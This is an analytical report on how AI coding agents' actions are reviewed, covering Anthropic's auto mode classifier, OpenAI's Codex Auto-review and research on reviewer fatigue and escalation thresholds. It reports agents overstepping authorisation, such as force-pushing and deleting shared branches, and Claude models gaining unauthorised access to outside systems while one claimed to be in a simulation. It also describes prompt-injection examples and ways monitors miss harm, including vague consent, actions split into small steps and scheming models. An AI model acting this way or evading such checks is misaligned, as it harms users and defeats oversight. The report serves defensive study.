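The reasoning step adds little overhead because most actions never reach it and the model can reuse its processing from the quick step. If the classifier still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed. A false alarm therefore usually causes one retry and does not interrupt the user.

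Since March, Anthropic has replaced the classifier's model, Sonnet 4.6, with Sonnet 5 and added protections for some settings files. It has also stopped using the classifier to decide whether a few very destructive commands can run. If Claude Code recognises a command that would delete the user's home directory, it asks her whether to run it. In the terminal, it refuses the command if she doesn't respond within two minutes.

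### What the classifier does not see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it, and a classifier that read this could approve the deletion even if the claim were false.

Anthropic also withholds the results of the agent's commands from the classifier, such as the contents of files and web pages, because an attacker can plant instructions there. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can detect that the agent is about to send passwords to an address the user never mentioned. A separate probe scans the incoming text and warns the agent if the text looks like an attempt to redirect it.

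If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a classifier that does not receive the results of the agent's commands cannot determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. But in Anthropic's tests on a set of real dangerous actions, the classifier did worse when it also received the agent's explanations and results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only the commands, though it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since restored a few facts from a source it trusts. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any such work and passes the answer to the classifier.

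### When the decision returns to a person

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If false alarms occurred at random at the March rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20. In practice they cluster, and according to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, which a person can add.

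The limit also stops an agent that keeps trying versions of the same dangerous action. If each version had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 43%.

Some runs have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. By late November, it skipped the blocked action and let the agent continue, which gets more work finished but means that the limit no longer stops an agent that keeps trying. In both versions, only blocks count towards the limit, so nobody is alerted if the classifier approves a dangerous action.

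### The boundaries people set

By default, the classifier trusts only the project's folder and the online copies already linked to it. Anthropic's configuration guide explains how a company can add its own code repositories, storage and web domains. Everything else is treated as external, so sending data there may count as a leak.

Administrators can write two kinds of block for the classifier. A hard denial, such as the built-in one against sending secrets outside the company, applies whatever the user asks for. A soft denial does not apply if the user specifically requests the action. Administrators can also require a person's approval for certain commands, such as publishing code, but that rule is matched against the start of a command, so it can miss the same action written another way. A user can also set a boundary in conversation, such as by telling Claude not to deploy anything until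 she has reviewed it. Anthropic warns that this boundary can disappear if the software shortens the record of the conversation, and recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

Setting boundaries takes much less time than approving every command, but it requires people to foresee the dangers. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed users at three companies for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people because he didn't want Claude to speak for him.

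### Stage results and mistaken consent

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on two sets of dangerous actions. The most informative set contained 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic's incident log includes examples of this, such as an agent that deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction.

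| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | With the reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, then at these rates the reasoning stage avoids about 810 false alarms but misses one more dangerous action. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the missed action does.

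The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do worse on those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, after one user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), Claude tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier counted the request as permission. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

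These errors help show where a person is still useful. A second model can judge what a force-push does at least as well as most users, but only the user knows whether she meant to allow one. When the danger is clear and the permission is vague, a short question to her could settle the matter in seconds. According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November, the answer "you can force-push" does not lift the block, because the user also has to name the branch.

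### Later hardening

Anthropic then hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks and withheld the others. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved changes.

On the attacks Apollo had kept back, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because Anthropic never saw the held-back attacks, the gain suggests that the classifier improved generally rather than just learning to recognise particular examples.

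However, the 7% doesn't replace the 17% from March, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious, while the March set consisted of well-meant actions that went too far. Extra facts about a repository help the classifier more in judging what a command will do than in judging what the user meant.

### Codex Auto-review

In OpenAI's Auto-review, a separate agent answers Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, in place of the user. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions, this reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

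OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions because Codex is trained to finish tasks and may treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. According to OpenAI, it can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to *Auto-review*, it gets relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. It could therefore check where job abc123 came from, but it may also read text that an attacker has planted, which Anthropic's design avoids. Neither company has published a test that isolates this choice across both products, so it is hard to say which design is better.

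Codex stops its current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also examines the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

Dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's traffic to measure how many the reviewer catches, so the company used synthetic cases for two of its tests. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions. The 99.3% figure covers only running an attacker's code, exposing secrets and uploading data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowered it to 90.2%. OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and its researchers often agreed, so the miss rate depends partly on what the company considers serious.

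A third test used whole sequences of actions, and the reviewer objected to at least one action in 96.1% of them. This measure is lenient because an objection to an early, minor step counts as a success even if the reviewer would have approved the harmful one.

The snapshot does not measure misses. A random audit could help estimate them, but it would have to cover the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never examined, as well as the 713 approvals.

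One test has compared the two products. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to make 720 attempts to mislead each agent with planted instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of the difference came from the models rather than the reviewers. Without a reviewer, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI had updated Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

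### Harm in flagged production sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts whose holders had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

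Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested. This is consistent with its experiment with 1,053 paid participants, in which auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands.

The production figures are weaker evidence than they look because they are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, and 63 of them contained serious harm. If the systems also flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, and 63 of those contained serious harm, the rate would fall from 6.3% to 2.4% without any reduction in harm. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, so something like this could happen if the safety systems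 flag more harmless behaviour in longer sessions.

Users also chose their own mode. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto who normally uses auto mode, told Vorwerck that he checks each step himself when Claude can change production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that can go badly wrong, and manual approval will look worse than it is. Differences in session length might bias the comparison the other way, because a longer session gives the agent more chances to do harm.

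The grading model may share the classifier's main weakness. It had to decide whether a user had explicitly asked for an action, which is the same kind of judgment that caused most of the classifier's misses in March. If it also accepts vague requests as permission, it will overlook some of the harm that the classifier let through for that reason, and auto mode will look better than it is.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published percentages without session counts, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error. It could address most of these objections by randomly assigning sessions to the two modes and having outside reviewers grade a random sample without knowing which mode each session used. For now, the comparison modestly supports auto mode as a default, but it cannot show how much harm the change prevented.

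### What the developers still leave to people

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode's classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". It considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who approved every action carefully. When it made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August, it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes personally. The November documentation has a similar warning about sensitive operations.

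In May, Anthropic wrote that any defence based on probabilities will miss something. The company has therefore put most of its engineering effort into containment, which limits what an agent can reach regardless of how its actions are reviewed. If a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, those actions do much less damage when the agent has no access to the production database.

OpenAI is similarly cautious. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that testers found cases in which it could be misled into approving an action. They also say it does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its goals. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. OpenAI therefore recommends using it alongside other forms of monitoring, including monitors that read the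 model's written reasoning.

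## Whether human reviewers catch rare dangerous actions

Checking by stakes, checking by suspicion and physical approval can all end with a human reviewer deciding whether to allow an action. This is worthwhile only if the reviewer recognises dangerous actions. Supporters of automated review doubt that reviewers usually will, and their best evidence is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026.

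### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also gave the commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode.

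The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Even a weak reviewer could be useful if she caught what the classifier missed. If people and the classifier had erred independently, people would have caught 13.6% of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 16. They caught six, and a shortfall that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so some commands were apparently hard for both. Blocking every command that either of them refused would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but people would still have had to answer every prompt. A reviewer who caught half of the classifier's misses would have raised the share to 94.5%.

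The table also shows that people refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, so $r$, the share of escalated dangerous actions that a reviewer stops, is about 15%. If people had made the final decision on every blocked command, and had decided as they did in the test, they would have allowed 800 dangerous commands that the classifier alone would have stopped. A warning that software had flagged the command might have made people more careful, but the experiment didn't test that.

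The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall.

The 13.6% figure may not apply to every reviewer. The testers were working on unfamiliar code, and their approvals had no real consequences. A developer protecting her own company's database has more reason to read a command and a better chance of understanding it. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment also covered only one kind of request, a command that interrupts other work, which is very different from the situation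 of an officer who approves two large payments a week. Anthropic also ran the experiment on its own product.

### Plans and permission requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This difference alone is not enough to conclude that people review well when requests are rare and concern larger choices.

Rejection rates don't measure whether reviewers catch rare dangerous actions. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject 0.1% of commands, far below the actual 3%. Many of the rejected plans may have been safe. To measure how well people review, researchers have to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

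In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 participants reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained one plausible error each, such as steps in the wrong order. Participants' judgments were generally less accurate on the tasks with errors. People can therefore overlook a mistake in a plan even when the plan is the main thing they have to review.

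Larger pieces of finished work give a similar result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%).

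That is almost three times the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but the difference may have little to do with the size of the choice. Defects were common in the programming study, and participants had minutes to examine each piece of code. Experience also mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people.

Anthropic's own figures provide a better test of whether asking people less often helps. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session had answered few prompts, yet they refused it only about 17% of the time. Asking less often might therefore prevent some of the decline without making people good at judging commands. But the testers may have brought habits from their everyday work, so a person who rarely sees such prompts at all could do better.

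Careful plan review also takes time. *Waypoint* (2026) compared an ordinary plan mode with a tool that lets users comment on and edit a coding agent's plan, over 32 sessions. Participants spent an average of 18 minutes reviewing and revising with the tool and 8 minutes without it. They still examined only some parts of the plan.

### How rarity raises the miss rate

When something becomes rarer, people miss a larger share of the cases that appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

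The effect also appears among experts at their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months, keeping cancer rare at about 1% of cases. None of the 14 radiologists reported suspecting that a case had been planted, and as a group they missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours, with cancer in half the cases, they missed 12%.

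In the later session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in routine work, so those seven were visible to people who expected to find some. However, the session differed from routine work in more than the number of cancers, because the radiologists also knew that they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

Part of the explanation is that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something rare. This can be sensible. Suppose wrongly refusing a harmless action costs $F$, allowing a dangerous one costs $L$, and a share $p$ of actions are dangerous. To keep the average loss low, a reviewer should refuse an action when its likelihood ratio exceeds

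$$\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{F}{L}$$

If the two errors are equally bad and half the actions are dangerous, any likelihood ratio above 1 justifies a refusal. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the ratio has to exceed 999. But if missing a dangerous deletion is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a safe action, the threshold drops to about 1. People seem to respond more to how rare a target is than to how much it matters. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* compared the effects of rarity and reward, and found that rarity affected performance more.

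*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated, but the direction was consistent.

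A change in reluctance alone does not explain the mammography results quite as well. The false alarm rate was 27% in the later session and 20% in routine work. In the standard model, where evidence from healthy and cancerous cases follows two bell curves of equal width, a change in reluctance large enough to raise misses from 12% to 30% should have cut false alarms to about 10%. The difference could be chance, since there were only 50 cases of each kind, or routine work may also make radiologists less accurate.

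People also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that in eye-tracking studies of baggage screening, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and answer "absent" faster as threats become rarer. By analogy, a person approving commands might read the first few words of a long line and assume that the rest is familiar, but no study here has tracked approvers' eye movements.

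If the effect carries over to agents, a good monitor also helps by raising the share of dangerous actions among those the reviewer reads. If 8% of the actions in her queue are dangerous, as in the earlier example, she should be less inclined to assume that each one is harmless than if only 0.1% were. Lowering the escalation threshold adds mostly harmless actions to the queue, which may reverse some of that gain.

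Even if 8% of actions are dangerous overall, some types of danger may almost never appear. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a mobile baggage-screening game and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees risky deletions may still miss an unusual change to who can read a file.

### Accepting work that looks finished

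Automation bias can lower detection even when errors are common. In the programming study, code with hidden defects passed the automated checks, and many participants accepted the result. They missed the defect in 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator therefore learns little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

The time participants spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had fixed the hidden defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair itself, so slowing everyone down would not necessarily help as much as the gap suggests.

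A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a task with a hidden defect came right after one where the checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Overall, participants did about as well before encountering a visible failure (39%) as after it (40%).

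Permission prompts can encourage the same acceptance by showing too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents affected users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so at least six reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and even an alert reviewer couldn't tell from the prompt what that code would do.

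### When more review lets more danger through

If accuracy falls with the number of cases, an operator can make a system less safe by escalating more of them. The share of dangerous actions stopped is $e \times r$, where $e$ is the share escalated. Changing the threshold therefore helps only if

$$e_2\,r_2 > e_1\,r_1$$

Suppose a lower threshold raises $e$, the share of dangerous cases sent to review, from 90% to 95% but doubles the queue from about 100 cases to 200. If a reviewer stopped half of the dangerous cases in the shorter queue, a drop to 47.4% in the longer one would cancel the benefit.

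Turan simulated this trade-off with the 125 hard coding actions described earlier. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable until she reaches her capacity $C$, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case until she reaches 20%. After $\ell$ reviews, her reliability is

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\ 1-0.02\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr)$$

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action up to her 25th review, but only 60% at her 45th and 20% from her 65th onwards. The best policy for her escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when everything was escalated. Under the best policy, some dangerous actions went ahead because the monitor never escalated them, but fewer went ahead because the reviewer was tired than when everything was escalated.

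Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue. If the reviewer's accuracy never fell, escalating everything would stop the most danger. The 64% is also not a recommendation for ordinary traffic, because about two-thirds of the test actions needed approval or blocking. An operator could also reduce the problem by putting the highest-scoring actions first, so that the reviewer sees them while fresh.

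Anthropic's testers started at 17%, far below the simulated reviewer's 100%. If fatigue caused their entire fall from 17% to 5%, and a lower threshold moved all of a reviewer's work from the early condition to the late one, the monitor would have to escalate 3.4 times as many dangerous actions to compensate. That is impossible if it already escalates more than 30% of them. Real reviewers would see some cases while fresh, so the loss would be smaller, but fatigue could still quickly outweigh a better $e$.

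### Showing reviewers the consequences

Some of the most encouraging results come from making each request clearer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that look harmless only when the earlier steps are ignored. For example, a user might tell an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, but the contents are not.

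The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about dangerous actions.

| What the screen showed | Dangerous actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
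| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference from the full log could plausibly range from 20 points fewer dangerous approvals to four points more. Reviewers also took twice as long with the clearest screen as with the short description, so they could handle about half as many requests.

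Even with that screen, people approved almost a quarter of the dangerous actions in a test where half the actions were dangerous. They would probably do worse if only one request in a hundred were dangerous. The statement also has to be correct, and in a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, the monitor behind it detected 89% of 120 violations. When software blocked the actions flagged by the monitor, without human review, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43% to 5%.

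Requiring people to answer a question before they approve has weaker support. Ghosh and colleagues asked some participants about the assumptions behind a plan and others what would happen if a step changed. The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically clear only against the group asked about changes, not against people who got no questions. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions. The researchers favour the assumptions questions, but because the results conflict, an operator should test the questions before adopting them.

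### Planted cases, rotation and second readers

Operators can plant test cases to measure how much a reviewer misses. Anthropic's method would work in daily use because it changes only a prompt's text and runs nothing. Evans and colleagues suggested routinely planting mammograms for quality control. Reviewers in their study missed 15 of 50 cases, which puts the true miss rate between about 19% and 44%. An operator who planted two dangerous actions a day would get a similarly precise estimate in 25 working days. The same tests would also give the auditor's recognition rate $q$.

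Planted cases may also make people more alert, but this is less certain. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners searched five sets of X-ray images. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

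Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets, and that they also raised false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues found a stronger low-prevalence effect in studies that told people after every case whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. An operator might therefore do better to tell reviewers about the planted cases they missed than to confirm each harmless approval.

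Feedback may also have helped in the programming study. Participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they started the next three. They fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. But everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain the improvement.

Rotation has less direct evidence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks, and suggest using missed planted cases to decide when someone needs a rest. They base these proposals on research into automation and have not tested them on people reviewing agents. If other reviewers perform like Anthropic's testers, replacing a reviewer before her fiftieth prompt might keep detection nearer 17% than 5%, but reviewers would still approve most dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend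 regularly practicing the underlying work without AI, because people who no longer do the work may lose the skill to judge it.

A second reader helps most under the two-person rule described earlier, in which each person decides separately and has a veto. Two people who each caught 70%, like the radiologists in routine screening, would together catch 91% if they erred independently. Real pairs will usually catch less than that because some cases are hard for everyone. Even so, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve detection beyond what two screeners achieved. If an operator can use only one of these methods, a second reader is probably better for catching danger, while planted cases are better for measuring how much both readers miss.

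## Whether the first check recognises what needs a second

Two careful readers with a veto can stop only the actions that reach them. In the formula $s = e \times r$, this limit is $e$, the share of dangerous actions that the first check escalates. The check may fail to escalate a dangerous action because it misses the danger, because it misjudges the stakes, or because the harm builds up through many steps that each look small. It may also work as designed but use a definition of danger that another reviewer would reject.

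### Agents that decide when to ask

Many agents make this first decision themselves, either acting or asking a person. *Act or Escalate?* tested how eight language models from four families make it. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labelled a comment toxic, and which of two films a user preferred. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

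The model should escalate when its chance of being right is below $1 - c/L$, where $c$ is the cost of an escalation and $L$ the cost of an error. The researchers told each model how reliable a simple rule was on similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. They estimated the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time. Solving the formula for $L/c$ gives the cost ratio that would make that accuracy the right threshold.

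| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Cost ratio that would justify this |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The researchers had stated no costs at this stage, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an operator whose errors cost four times as much as an escalation needs a threshold of 75%, and the nearest model's threshold was six points away. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower the threshold by 38 points even if no one changed a setting. The thresholds over 100% come from extending a fitted line, and mean the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right.

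The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. The researchers withheld the reliability figure and inferred each model's estimate from its escalation rate. These estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy was 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some groups of loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some groups of comments. An operator who checked only the average would have missed these errors.

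Overconfidence is costly when errors are expensive. Suppose an error costs ten times as much as an escalation, so that acting without a second check is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. A model that is right 78% of the time but has 97% confidence in every case will never escalate, and its errors will cost 2.2 times as much as escalating every case.

Prompting helped when it both stated the costs and let the model reason at length. Without either, Qwen3.5-9B made the best choice for a cost ratio of four in 62% of cases. Stating the ratio alone raised this to 64% and extended reasoning alone left it unchanged, but the two together raised it to 79%. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini from 65% to 87%. Training worked better still. After learning from worked examples that calculated the expected cost, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which its training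 did not include.

That result depended on the researchers supplying the reliability figure. Without it, the trained model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it scored between 48% and 68%. Training had taught the model to weigh a known risk against a known cost, but not to recognise when it was likely to be wrong. An agent about to change a database usually knows neither the risk nor the cost. The operator can supply the cost for common types of action, but the agent or a monitor still has to estimate the risk.

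The predictions were about bookings and films, and the models tested are well behind the best of late 2026. Newer models' self-assessments may be more accurate, but an operator would have to test that for each model and type of work.

### When the check misreads the stakes

A check can correctly identify what an action does and still treat it as harmless because it is wrong about where the action is happening. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

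Anthropic then tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning after the event would have caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake. The auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three, and the company's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Designers should therefore use something like a network log to establish whether a system is real, rather than rely on the agent's account of it.

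Anthropic's search for further incidents used such a sign. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had relied on an AI agent's search and missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them. The new search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is weak evidence about the miss rate, which could still be as high as 53%, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

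### Many small steps

US banks must report cash deposits of more than \$10,000. Someone might try to avoid the report by depositing \$9,000 on each of three days instead of \$27,000 at once. US law therefore makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report, and banks must add together cash that they know the same person deposited on one business day.

An AI agent can split an action into pieces too small to trigger review without intending to avoid it. If an operator requires review for code changes of more than 500 lines, an agent that works in 50-line pieces will never trigger it. The same problem arises if the operator weighs the cost of review against the expected loss one step at a time. Suppose each of 100 steps has an expected loss of \$30. A \$20 review that catches half of errors would save only \$15 per step, so every step would go ahead without review. But the expected loss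 for the whole sequence is \$3,000, and a single \$200 review that prevented half of that loss would save \$1,500.

A cumulative limit escalates an action when it would push the total over some period past a threshold. With a limit of \$10,000 a day, an agent can pay out almost \$3.65 million a year without review. If the same limit applies to any 30-day period, the agent can pay out only about \$120,000 a year. The longer period also sends more routine payments to review, since an agent that makes \$500 of them a day would reach the limit in 20 days. An operator could combine several limits, such as \$10,000 for one payment, \$20,000 for a day and \$100,000 for a month.

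The period should roll forward continuously, because a counter that resets at midnight allows one large payment just before and another just after. The payment server should also keep one total for the whole account, because ten copies of an agent with separate counters can together spend ten times the limit.

Cumulative limits work for things that add up, such as money, deleted records or messages sent. They do not help in cases like the auditor's invoice file described earlier, where copying the rows and sending the file each looked harmless. A check has to examine both steps together to find the problem, which means keeping a record for as long as the harm might take to develop. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post about the company's own report, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because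 it caught several attacks made through stolen accounts only by looking across many requests. This disadvantages customers who had chosen to have nothing kept.

### When reviewers disagree about danger

So far a dangerous action has been one that everybody would call dangerous. But Turan's three simulated reviewers, who labelled 125 coding-agent actions as safe, needing approval or to be blocked, had an agreement score of only 0.52. The score, called kappa, compares how often reviewers agree, $P_o$, with how often they would agree by chance, $P_e$:

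$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Jarmak gives an example that shows why the correction matters. Two graders pass the same 85 of 100 cases, fail the same five, and disagree on ten, so they agree 90% of the time. Because each passes 90% of cases, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa is only 0.44. For Turan's reviewers, if chance alone would have produced 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.52 would mean that they agreed in about 71% of comparisons.

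The cautious reviewer and the one concerned with compliance agreed fairly well (0.71), but the pragmatic reviewer agreed less with them (0.42 and 0.47). The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. Suppose a monitor escalated exactly the 38 actions that the pragmatic reviewer considered dangerous. Its miss rate would be zero by that reviewer's labels. But the cautious reviewer considered 80 actions dangerous, so by those labels the monitor would miss at least 42 of them, or 53%.

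Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did, and they would presumably agree easily on the thousands of file reads in an ordinary day. But much of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept, which a better monitor cannot settle. An operator has to decide in advance what an agent may do without asking, such as installing a software package or deploying to a test server. The monitor's miss rate can then at least be measured against a written policy.

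### Whether a second model catches what the first missed

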